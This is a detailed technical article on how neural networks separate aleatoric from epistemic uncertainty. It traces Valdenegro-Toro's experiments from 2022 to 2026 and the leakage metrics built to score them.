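# Matias Valdenegro-Toro on separating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in neural networks

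## Two kinds of uncertainty and how a neural network estimates them

Matias Valdenegro-Toro is a machine learning researcher at the University of Groningen who studies how neural networks estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Some networks output two uncertainty estimates with each prediction, one for noise in the data and one for gaps in what the network has learned. Since 2022, Valdenegro-Toro and several co-authors have tested whether these estimates are right.

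The right response to a network's uncertainty depends on its cause. A network that has to name the object in a photograph may be just as unsure when the photograph is too dark to show anything as when it is sharp and well lit but shows an object unlike anything in the training data. A person may well recognise the unfamiliar object, so it makes sense to ask one. But nobody can recognise the object in the dark photograph, so the only useful step is to take another. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026), which Valdenegro-Toro co-wrote, uses a similar pair of pictures.

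### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data of the same kind does not remove it. For example, training on more dark photographs would not make a dark photograph any easier to read. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model can reduce it. A network that is uncertain about an unfamiliar object would probably recognise it after training on pictures of it. Total uncertainty, which many papers call predictive uncertainty, is the uncertainty of a prediction before it is split into these two parts.

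*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili faces the same two possible answers as with the coin, and may be just as unsure. A dictionary can settle what the word means, but even the best model of the coin can only give probabilities.

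The same survey notes that "reducible" is a blurry criterion. Two classes may overlap when the data record a single feature but separate cleanly when another is added, which removes uncertainty that had looked aleatoric. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, define epistemic uncertainty as the kind that enough data can explain away. Their poster for the paper adds that a more precise sensor can explain away the aleatoric kind. A better camera would do this for the dark photograph. So aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only if the way of collecting data stays fixed.

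The textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty similarly holds only if "more data" can include data from a new source. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. Inputs come in two types, A and B. Every training example is of type A, and its label is a fair coin flip. Every type B input has the same label, a hidden bit, and the task is to predict it. Type A examples give no information about the hidden bit, however many there are, but a single type B example reveals it. The standard entropy formula counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, although more type A data never reduces it. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes from epistemic uncertainty that only different data removes. The unfamiliar object is an example of the second kind if the camera that supplies the training pictures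 never captures one.

Definitions vary across the field. De Jong and colleagues formally model the data as a fixed function f′(x) plus noise whose size may depend on the input x. Aleatoric uncertainty is this noise, and epistemic uncertainty is the distance between f′(x) and the function the network has learned. Because f′ is unknown in real problems, a network can only estimate the two quantities.

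### Many predictions for one input

A single network's output is a poor measure of its epistemic uncertainty. Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns one raw score per class into probabilities that add up to one. A softmax probability of 0.99 should not be read as confidence, as Gal and Ghahramani (2015) explained in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Far from the training data, the raw scores are extrapolations, and the softmax can turn an extreme score into a probability close to 1 even when the data gave no information about the input.

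The usual remedy is to collect predictions from many versions of the network that all fit the training data reasonably well. The versions should agree where the data determine the answer, and can differ elsewhere. The ideal Bayesian method would calculate how plausible every possible setting of the network's weights is, given the data, and average the predictions in proportion to that plausibility. This calculation is infeasible for neural networks, so researchers approximate it. Valdenegro-Toro compares four such approximations, or uncertainty methods.

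Ensembles are the most direct method. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several copies of one architecture (five by default) on the same data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Performance got worse when they also gave each copy its own random resample of the data.

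MC-Dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero, which makes the network less likely to memorise the training examples. Gal and Ghahramani leave dropout on at prediction time and run the same input through the network many times, with a different random set of units zeroed in each pass. The method works on any network already trained with dropout.

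*DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks* (Mobiny, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) presents MC-DropConnect, which randomly sets individual weights to zero, whereas MC-Dropout removes whole units. Like MC-Dropout, it continues to do this at prediction time and collects the outputs of repeated passes.

*Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) presents a sampling method for training networks in which every weight has a learned mean plus a random perturbation. The perturbations make the network's predictions differ. Normally, all the examples in a training batch share one perturbation, which makes the updates noisy. Flipout randomly flips the signs of the perturbation for each example, so that each gets something close to its own draw. This takes roughly twice as much computation as sharing one perturbation.

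Disagreement among the versions is only an indirect measure of epistemic uncertainty, and it can be a bad one. Young analysed ensembles of linear models that have more weights than training examples. The variance of their predictions grows with the square of the spread of the starting weights, so doubling the spread quadruples the apparent epistemic uncertainty even though the data have not changed. Ensembles of 256 models trained by gradient descent matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. Practical ensembles are not linear, and choices such as stopping training early also affect how much their predictions vary, so the result does not give the size of the error in a real system. It does show that a training setting can change how much the models disagree without changing what the data leave uncertain.

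### Splitting the variance

In regression, where the task is to predict a number, the split starts with a network that has two outputs: a mean μ, which is its best guess, and a variance σ², which is the noise it expects around that guess. For an example with true value y, training minimises

(log σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

A larger σ² reduces the penalty for error in predicting y but increases the logarithmic term. For a given squared error, the sum is smallest when σ² equals that squared error. Over many examples, the variance output therefore settles near the typical squared error for similar inputs. Kendall and Gal stress that training requires no labels for the uncertainty.

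Now let an uncertainty method produce M predictions for a single input, with means μ₁ to μ_M and variances σ₁² to σ_M². Combine them by picking one prediction at random and drawing a value y from it. If the draw comes from prediction i, the average of y² is σᵢ² + μᵢ². A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so the combined variance is

total = average of σᵢ² + average of μᵢ² − (average of μᵢ)²

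By the same rule, the last two terms are the variance of the means. That leaves

total = average of σᵢ² + variance of μᵢ

This is the law of total variance. The mean of the predicted variances is the aleatoric estimate, since it is the noise that would remain if the weights were known exactly. The variance of the predicted means is the epistemic estimate, and it is zero when every version of the network predicts the same mean. Kendall and Gal combined the two this way for MC-Dropout. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, extended this to the other uncertainty methods, which works because the algebra is the same however the M predictions are produced. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) still lists the split under variance-based measures, with total uncertainty as the sum of the two parts.

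For a familiar input, an ensemble of five networks might predict means of 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.9, with variances of 0.30, 0.34, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.26. The aleatoric estimate is the average variance, 0.30. The means average 2.0, and their squared distances from that average are 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. The epistemic estimate is the average of these squared distances, 0.02. Total uncertainty is the sum of the two estimates, 0.32, and nearly all of it comes from noise.

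For an unfamiliar input, the variances might stay the same while the means become 1, 3, 2, 4 and 0. The ensemble's best guess, the average of these means, is still 2. The squared distances from it are now 1, 1, 0, 4 and 4, so the epistemic estimate is 2.0 and the total is 2.30. The aleatoric estimate is still 0.30 only because the example holds the variances fixed. In a real network, the variance output for an unfamiliar input is also an extrapolation, and the formula does not keep it constant.

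### Splitting the entropy

A classifier outputs probabilities for a set of classes, and the usual measure of how spread out they are is entropy. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A prediction that puts all its probability on one class has zero entropy, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit.

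The information-theoretic method applies this measure twice to the M sampled predictions. The entropy of their average is the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies is the aleatoric estimate, and the remainder is epistemic:

epistemic = H(average of pᵢ) − average of H(pᵢ)

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, present this split alongside the one based on variance. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the weights. Mobiny and colleagues explain it as the amount one would learn about the weights from seeing the true label. This amount is small if the network already has the region well covered.

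Suppose four networks must choose between "cat" and "dog". For the dark photograph, all four give each class a probability of 0.5. The average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic estimate is zero. For the clear photograph of an unfamiliar animal, two networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1. The average is again 0.5 for each class, with 1 bit of entropy, so the averaged probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two photographs. But each separate prediction has only about 0.47 bits, which leaves an epistemic estimate of about 0.53 bits.

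The variance split also has a counterpart for classifiers, the Gaussian-logits method, in which the network predicts a mean and a variance for each class score before the scores become probabilities. The information-theoretic method doesn't need the extra variance output, but its two parts add up to a total that can't exceed a limit set by the number of classes.

### What the two estimates are supposed to track

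Some early results suggested that the estimates measure the kinds of uncertainty they are named after. Depeweg and colleagues built a regression problem in which the noise varied with the input and the 750 training inputs clustered in three regions, with few in between. Their epistemic estimate was high where data were scarce, while total uncertainty did not identify those places. However, the quality of the split depended on how well they approximated the ideal Bayesian calculation. One setting of their approximation agreed with a reference method that needed much more computation, but other settings did not.

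Kendall and Gal tested the idea on images, using MC-Dropout with 50 passes per input. Their networks estimated the distance to each point in photographs from the Make3D dataset and labeled each pixel of road scenes from the CamVid dataset. They trained on a quarter, half or all of the data, then tested on held-out images from the same dataset and on unrelated indoor images.

| Training data | Test images | Distance: aleatoric | Distance: epistemic | Labelling: aleatoric | Labelling: epistemic (×10⁻³) |
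|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Same dataset | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half | Same dataset | 0.521 | 4.38 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All | Same dataset | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter | Indoor | 0.388 | 15.0 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All | Indoor | 0.461 | 4.87 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The results on the distance task fit the theory well. With four times the data, the epistemic estimate fell by almost two thirds while the aleatoric estimate hardly changed, and only the epistemic estimate rose on the indoor images. Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for inputs unlike the training data. Their labelling results fit that conclusion poorly, because the fully trained network's aleatoric estimate more than doubled on the indoor images, from 0.111 to 0.264. They also found that networks modelling only aleatoric or only epistemic uncertainty rank pixels in much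 the same order, and inferred that each estimate partly compensates when the other is missing.

Some mixing of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is to be expected, because the variance output learns from squared errors, which contain both the noise in the example and the network's misfit. A network that has learned too little makes larger errors, which can raise its variance output as though the data were noisier. A network that fits its training examples too closely makes errors smaller than the true noise, which lowers the aleatoric estimate. The law of total variance does not reveal either problem, because it holds for any means and variances, including wrong ones.

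People who use the two estimates separately need them to be disentangled, meaning that each responds only to its own kind of uncertainty. A correct total does not guarantee this. When one kind of uncertainty changes the estimate of the other, the change is called leakage. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori state a strict version of the expectation, in which the two kinds should not interact and the aleatoric estimate should not depend on the uncertainty method at all, because aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the data. De Jong and colleagues find the same assumption in applications that use the estimates to locate the source of a model's uncertainty.

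## The 2022 experiments with Daniel Saromo Mori

In June 2022, at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori presented a test of this expectation. Saromo Mori worked at the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru. They replaced one uncertainty method with another and checked whether only the epistemic estimate changed. They did this for fitting a noisy curve and for naming the emotion on a face.

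Their ensemble had five networks, and the other methods made 20 passes per input. MC-Dropout zeroed each unit with probability 0.25, and MC-DropConnect zeroed each weight with probability 0.10. The baseline was an ordinary network with a variance output for estimating aleatoric uncertainty. It made only one prediction per input, so it could not estimate epistemic uncertainty.

### From class scores to two entropies

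The variance split from the law of total variance worked unchanged for the curve. Classifiers need an extra step because a softmax gives probabilities without a separate variance. The Gaussian-logits method, which Kendall and Gal devised for MC-Dropout, puts the variance on the raw class scores, or logits.

The network ends in two parallel layers. With eight classes, one layer outputs eight mean scores and the other outputs eight variances. To get probabilities, the method draws a random score for each class from a normal distribution with that class's mean and variance, then applies the softmax to the scores. It does this N times and averages the results. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori call this procedure the sampling softmax. The method samples because no exact formula for the average is known. The draws take little computation because only this last step repeats, not the whole network.

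Suppose the mean scores are 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". With no variance, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. With a large variance, three draws might put "cat" ahead by 6, ahead by 2 and behind by 2. The probabilities are then 0.998, 0.88 and 0.12, which average 0.67. The prediction is much less confident, even though the average lead is still 2. Training compares the averaged probabilities with the labels, so the network can learn to output large variances where the labels are hard to predict.

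At prediction time, the uncertainty method produces several sets of means and variances for the same input. The uncertainty is split as in regression, except that each class has its own aleatoric and epistemic variance. To get a single number for each type of uncertainty, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori run the sampling softmax twice from the average mean scores, once with the aleatoric variances and once with the epistemic variances. The entropies of the two results are the final estimates. The aleatoric and epistemic variances can be added together, but the two entropies do not add up to the entropy of the full prediction.

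Because both runs start from the same means, an ambiguous input can raise the epistemic entropy even when the networks agree. If every network gives "cat" and "dog" equal mean scores for the dark photograph, the networks agree completely, so the epistemic variance is zero. But the softmax of two equal scores is 0.5 for each class, so the epistemic entropy is 1 bit, the highest value possible with two classes. The information-theoretic method would give zero. The formula causes this leakage regardless of what the networks have learned.

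Kendall and Gal had not explained how to choose the number of draws, N. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori compared the probabilities from smaller samples with those from 100,000 draws, and measured how often a small sample changed the winning class. They found that at least 100 draws were needed to bring these changes to zero, and used 100 in their own experiments. However, they measured the changes for only two score distributions. The standard deviation of an averaged probability after 100 draws can be as large as 0.05, so the winning class could still change when two classes are nearly tied.

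### Two losses for learning the noise

The training loss for the curve was the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL), the usual choice for a network that outputs a mean and a variance: L_NLL = (log σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). Training with this loss can make a poor fit look like noise. An example's influence on the predicted mean is its error divided by its predicted variance, |y − μ|/σ². Once the network predicts a large variance somewhere, the examples there have little influence, so the fit improves slowly and the variance stays large. Kendall and Gal had considered this weighting an advantage because it limits the damage from wrong labels. It does help if the variance reflects noise, but not if the network hasn't learned that region yet.

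In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a simple sine curve with very little noise. After ten million updates with the NLL loss, it still had not fitted the whole curve, and it predicted a high variance where the fit was poor. A network trained on squared error alone reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. In a separate task of predicting how objects move, the NLL network effectively ignored the most important examples, the ones that captured the physical interactions.

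Their remedy, the β-NLL loss, multiplies the loss of each example by a power of its predicted variance:

L_β-NLL = stop(σ^(2β)) × L_NLL

The "stop" tells the training algorithm to treat the factor as a fixed number, so that the network can't lower its loss by shrinking the factor. The pull on the mean becomes |y − μ|/σ^(2−2β). Consider one example with an error of 0.1 and another with an error of 1, where each predicted variance equals the squared error:

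| β | Pull of the well-fitted example | Pull of the badly fitted example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary NLL) | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (same pull as squared error) | 0.1 | 1 |

With the ordinary loss, the example with ten times the error has a tenth of the influence. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori used β = 0.5, which Seitzer and colleagues had found generally gave the best compromise between accurate means and good likelihoods. Seitzer and colleagues had studied the loss only as a way to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, so its effect on the epistemic estimate was still unknown.

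### The noisy curve

The points for the regression test came from the formula

y = x sin(x) + ε₁x + ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent random draws from the same normal distribution, centred on zero. The second adds constant noise, while the first adds noise that grows with x. Together they give a standard deviation proportional to √(1 + x²). The noise at x = 10 is about ten times the noise at x = 0, and at x = 15 it is half as large again. Small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units trained on 1,000 points between 0 and 10. Another 200 points between 10 and 15 served as out-of-distribution inputs.

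MC-Dropout and MC-DropConnect gave epistemic estimates that were too high within the training range under both losses. With ordinary NLL, the ensemble and Flipout gave epistemic estimates that were too low beyond 10. The β-NLL loss was meant to improve the noise estimate, but it also changed these epistemic estimates. It raised the ensemble's, as it should, but lowered Flipout's.

For inputs beyond 10, the true noise keeps growing, but the ensemble and Flipout gave constant aleatoric estimates. The baseline network's estimate kept growing. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori inferred that the ensemble and Flipout had learned only the constant part of the noise, and concluded that aleatoric estimates are unreliable out of distribution.

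The flat estimates are probably not leakage. Leakage would mean that the rise in epistemic uncertainty beyond 10 had changed the aleatoric estimate, but that estimate stayed flat. It failed to track aleatoric uncertainty, which is a different fault. The training data could not have prevented this, because points between 0 and 10 fit noise that levels off at 10 just as well as noise that keeps growing. Kendall and Gal expected aleatoric uncertainty not to increase for inputs unlike the training data, so the flat estimates even seem correct by their standard.

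Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that aleatoric uncertainty is only meaningful in-distribution, because it describes which labels might occur for a given input, and an input that never occurs has no such distribution. That argument is less convincing for the curve, since the formula defines the noise at x = 12 as clearly as at x = 8. There is a right answer, but the network cannot learn it from the data, so "failed extrapolation" is the better description.

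The baseline's success does not show that an ordinary network models the noise better. The ensemble consists of five copies of the baseline with different random starting weights, and its aleatoric estimate is the average of their variances. Five rising curves can't have a flat average, so the variance of at least one copy must have stopped rising or fallen. The difference between the baseline and any such copy comes from chance in training, not from the uncertainty method. The task also suited the baseline, because networks of this type extrapolate in straight lines far from the data, and the standard deviation of this noise happens to grow in almost a straight line.

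The case for expecting leakage is stronger within the training range, at least for MC-Dropout. Each training pass uses a different random set of units, so the predicted mean varies between passes. The squared errors contain this variation as well as the noise. If the variance output fits those errors well, its average will include the spread of the means, which is the epistemic estimate. The total then counts that spread twice. An ensemble avoids this problem because its members train separately, so their disagreement doesn't enter any member's training error.

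### Faces with ten opinions each

The classification test used FER+, a set of face images that Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) labelled through crowdsourcing in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*. Ten people looked at each face, and each chose one of eight options: neutral, happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or contempt. The votes give a probability for each emotion, and the entropy of these probabilities roughly measures how ambiguous the face is. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained eight-layer networks on these probabilities rather than on only the emotion with the most votes.

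| Method | Test accuracy | Test loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 77.8% | 0.130 |
| MC-Dropout | 76.7% | 0.124 |
| Baseline | 74.8% | 0.218 |
| MC-DropConnect | 74.3% | 0.167 |
| Flipout | 70.1% | 0.150 |

Accuracy measures only whether the network's top choice matches the annotators' top choice, while the loss compares the full sets of probabilities. The ensemble was the most accurate, but MC-Dropout had the lowest loss. Neither metric measures how well a method separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

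Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori chose the five test images of faces with the highest entropy in the annotators' votes, and plotted the aleatoric and epistemic probabilities from each method. In most cases the aleatoric probabilities resembled the votes. The epistemic probabilities varied more between methods than the aleatoric ones did, which is at least the direction the researchers expected.

The resemblance to the votes is weaker evidence than it looks. The aleatoric probabilities come from the average means and the average predicted variances, and training had fitted almost the same quantity to the votes on other faces. A good match therefore shows that the network predicts votes well on new faces, but not that its aleatoric estimate excludes epistemic uncertainty.

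Flipout stood out because its epistemic uncertainty was zero on all five images, even though its top choice was wrong on three of them. On one of those three faces, every other method was also wrong, but the ensemble and MC-Dropout had the highest epistemic estimates. A system that refers images to a person when epistemic uncertainty is high would not have referred any of Flipout's errors. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori called the behaviour most likely incorrect and advised against using Flipout when separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty matters.

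They suspected that Flipout's variance reduction had removed the epistemic uncertainty. But Flipout reduces the noise in the training updates, which need not make the learned weights less spread out. A likelier cause is that they ran Flipout without its prior, a distribution that describes plausible weights before training. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) splits the training loss for random weights into a part that depends on the data and a "complexity cost" that depends on the prior. With a bell-shaped prior, the complexity cost grows without limit as the spread of a weight shrinks to zero. Without a prior, no part of the loss keeps the spread from shrinking, and random changes to the weights usually make the fit worse, so training tends to remove them. Repeated passes through the network then give nearly identical predictions. In later tests with a prior, Flipout separated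 the two kinds of uncertainty comparatively well.

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori recommended ensembles, with the β-NLL loss for regression and the sampling softmax for classification. They also concluded that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty interact when a network learns them, contrary to what the definitions suggest.

### What the design could not separate

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori based the recommendation on judgement by eye and had no score for the quality of the separation. Their descriptions of the same curves sometimes conflict. They list Flipout and ensembles as the best methods for epistemic uncertainty on the curve, but later write that Flipout produced almost none in either task. They also praise MC-DropConnect with β-NLL for its separation on the curve, but don't explain why the ensemble should rank above it. In their conclusion, they call for a metric of disentangling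 quality.

Five faces are too few for a ranking, and the five selected are all extremely ambiguous, so they can't show whether the aleatoric estimate is lower for a clear face. They also don't include an unfamiliar kind of image, for which the epistemic estimate should rise. The accuracy figures cover the whole test set, but the ensemble's lead over MC-Dropout is only 1.1 percentage points. Barsoum and colleagues trained each network five times when they compared ways of training on this dataset, because accuracy varied with the random starting weights and the differences they were looking for were about as small.

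The methods also differed in how well they had learned the task. The accuracies of Flipout and the ensemble differed by almost eight points. The aleatoric estimate could therefore change with the uncertainty method because of a worse fit, rather than anything specific to the method. That would still be leakage, but choosing another method would help only if it also improved the fit.

De Jong and colleagues in Valdenegro-Toro's own group later pointed out a more basic problem, which is that the 2022 results can't show whether the interaction lies in the estimates or in the data. A face half covered by a hand may be hard for anyone to read and also rare in the training set. Both kinds of uncertainty are then high, so even perfectly separate estimates should both be high. The same problem applies to the curve beyond 10, where the noise and the epistemic uncertainty increase together. To detect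 leakage, an experiment has to change one kind of uncertainty while keeping the other fixed, and neither of the 2022 tests did this.

They also doubt that annotator disagreement is a safe measure of aleatoric uncertainty. People may disagree about a face because its expression is ambiguous, or because the relevant detail is hard to spot. A better observer or model could learn to find that detail, so this part of the disagreement would be epistemic. Barsoum and colleagues mention another source of disagreement, the very low pay per image, which rewards crowd workers for speed over care. Even the majority emotion depended heavily on the number of annotators, matching that of all ten only 46% of the time with three annotators and about 67% with five. An estimate that reproduces the votes perfectly would therefore also reproduce hasty answers and missed details, and would still have been treated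 as a success in the 2022 comparison.

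## Measuring the leakage, 2023 to 2026

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori had examined only variance-based splits. The information-theoretic method, which is more popular for classifiers, can leak for a different reason. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to the way the method's two estimates add up, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2023.

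### A limit that the two estimates share

With two classes, the total entropy can't exceed 1 bit, or 0.693 with natural logarithms. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates add up to the total, so a high value of one limits the other. Every network predicts 50/50 for the dark photograph, so the aleatoric estimate is 0.693 and the epistemic estimate is correctly 0. But if every network also predicts 50/50 for an unfamiliar animal, the epistemic estimate is again 0, which is too low.

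In the earlier example, half the networks gave 90/10 and the other half 10/90, so the same total split into 0.325 aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic (0.47 and 0.53 bits). The method therefore detects an unfamiliar input only if the networks make different, fairly confident predictions for it.

De Jong and colleagues produced this failure with artificial data in which two classes overlapped more and more towards the right. They trained a small network with MC-Dropout. Its epistemic estimate rose to the left of the training data, as it should, but not to the right, where the aleatoric estimate was already high.

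Wimmer and colleagues also argue that no additive split can be right at the start of learning. A model that has seen no data should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the labels are coin flips. On this view, total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true noise.

The entropy formula avoids the contradiction only because its epistemic part is below its maximum for an ignorant model. If a model gives equal weight to every probability of "cat" between 0 and 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic part reaches 1 bit only when half the predictions give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the epistemic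 part measures conflict between predictions more than ignorance.

The figure of 0.72 bits is the correct average of the noise over all the possibilities the model considers, but it describes the model's beliefs rather than the data. Anyone who takes it for noise in the data would conclude that more examples can't help much, even though the model has not yet seen any.

### Does a high correlation mean failure?

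In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested nineteen ways of estimating uncertainty on two photograph datasets, ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and much smaller images. Twelve of the methods give a range of predictions for each image, so the information-theoretic split applies to them. For each of these methods, they ranked the test images by aleatoric estimate and by epistemic estimate, then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the order is identical.

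On ImageNet, the correlations between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve were at least 0.88. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the two estimates capture much the same thing and that none of the methods separates them.

De Jong and colleagues object, as they did to the 2022 tests, that the estimates should correlate when the true uncertainties do. A high correlation on ordinary test data can therefore come from the data as well as from leakage.

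Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They noted that ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, and tried to estimate how much correlation this makes unavoidable by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same images. The correlation was at most 0.45, well below 0.78.

That figure is only a rough upper limit, because human disagreement is a noisy measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Even when Mucsányi and colleagues picked each method's best estimate for predicting the disagreement, almost all methods reached only 0.37 to 0.46. The true overlap between the two kinds of uncertainty could therefore be larger than 0.45, but it could also be smaller, because the calculation relies on epistemic estimates that may contain leakage.

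They had better evidence that the two estimates need not be strongly correlated on ImageNet. One of their methods measures how far an image lies from the training classes in the network's internal representation. Its estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the entropy of an ordinary classifier. But a low correlation doesn't prove that either estimate is right, and the distance measure had trained on the same kind of corrupted images that it detected best.

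### Changing one uncertainty at a time

To avoid this problem, de Jong, Andreea Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. The first version of their study, *How Disentangled Are Your Classification Uncertainties?*, appeared in August 2024. Matthia Sabatelli joined them for the June 2025 version, *Measuring Uncertainty Disentanglement Error in Classification*, which introduced a single score for how well the two kinds are separated. The February 2026 version added formal conditions, proofs and a test on ImageNet.

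They vary epistemic uncertainty by training the same network on 1% to 100% of the training data, keeping the class proportions fixed. With less data, the epistemic estimate should rise, but the aleatoric estimate should stay the same on average because the images are no noisier.

To change aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffle the labels of 0% to 100% of the examples, separately in the training and test data. The aleatoric estimate should rise with the share of shuffled labels, and the epistemic estimate should stay roughly constant. Wimmer and colleagues had instead lowered the resolution of the images. Their aleatoric estimates rose and their epistemic estimates mostly stayed very low, even for images of 3 × 3 pixels. But lowering the resolution may also make the task harder to learn, so it's unclear how the epistemic estimate should have changed.

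For each manipulation, de Jong and colleagues correlate the average estimate on the test set with the network's error rate. A correlation of 1 means that the estimate rises in a straight line with the error rate, and −1 means that it falls in a straight line. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

| Split and uncertainty method | Less data: aleatoric (ideal 0) | Less data: epistemic (ideal 1) | Shuffled labels: aleatoric (ideal 1) | Shuffled labels: epistemic (ideal 0) |
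|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-theoretic, ensemble | −0.902 | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.312 |
| Information-theoretic, MC-Dropout | −0.876 | 0.994 | 0.933 | 0.266 |
| Information-theoretic, MC-DropConnect | −0.728 | 0.917 | 0.981 | 0.486 |
| Information-theoretic, Flipout | 0.130 | 0.899 | 0.585 | 0.484 |
| Gaussian-logits, ensemble | −0.900 | 0.106 | 0.974 | 0.996 |
| Gaussian-logits, MC-Dropout | −0.852 | 0.130 | 0.962 | 0.975 |
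| Gaussian-logits, MC-DropConnect | −0.695 | 0.778 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Gaussian-logits, Flipout | 0.453 | 0.848 | 0.751 | 0.725 |

The Gaussian-logits method fails badly when the labels are shuffled. Its epistemic estimate follows the label noise almost perfectly for three of the four uncertainty methods. This is probably because its formula leaks aleatoric uncertainty into the epistemic estimate when noisy labels push the average class scores together.

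The information-theoretic method gives much better epistemic estimates, which follow the amount of data closely and change less when labels are shuffled. Its main fault is that the aleatoric estimate falls as the training data shrink, except with Flipout. The shared limit can't be the whole explanation, because the Gaussian-logits ensemble has almost the same correlation (−0.900) and its two entropies don't have to add up to a particular total.

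Memorisation is a more likely cause. De Jong and colleagues had found that networks trained for a fixed number of passes learned too little from small datasets, which raised their aleatoric estimates. They therefore increased the number of passes in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset. A network that normally passes over the training images 100 times would pass over a 1% sample 10,000 times, giving it many chances to memorise the images and become overconfident.

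Other results support this suspicion. Mucsányi and colleagues repeated part of the test on CIFAR-10 and found the opposite trend. Their ensemble's average aleatoric estimate fell from 0.235 with 10% of the data to 0.084 with all of it. Wimmer and colleagues also found that aleatoric estimates fell with more data in three of four cases. If the training schedule can reverse the direction of the leakage, some schedule in between might keep the average nearly constant. The test would then partly measure how well the researchers had tuned the training.

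### Four conditions and one score

The 2026 version sets out what a clean separation requires. Write U_a and U_e for the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and u_a and u_e for the estimates. The four conditions are:

- u_a rises and falls with U_a (consistency)
- u_e rises and falls with U_e (consistency)
- u_a does not respond to U_e (orthogonality)
- u_e does not respond to U_a (orthogonality)

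Mucsányi and colleagues had listed almost the same conditions, but stated them as correlations across a dataset. Perfect estimates can fail the correlation version if U_a and U_e are themselves correlated in the data, so de Jong and colleagues measure each condition with one of their two manipulations.

The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE) averages the departures from the four ideal correlations, where ρ stands for the correlation:

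UDE = (|ρ(u_a, U_a) − 1| + |ρ(u_e, U_e) − 1| + |ρ(u_a, U_e)| + |ρ(u_e, U_a)|) / 4

For the information-theoretic ensemble on CIFAR-10, this gives (0.073 + 0.042 + 0.902 + 0.312) / 4 = 0.332. A perfect separation would score 0. A score near 0.5 can mean no separation at all, because a method that gave the same number for both kinds of uncertainty would score 0.5 if that number followed the error rate perfectly. It would meet both consistency conditions and fail both orthogonality conditions.

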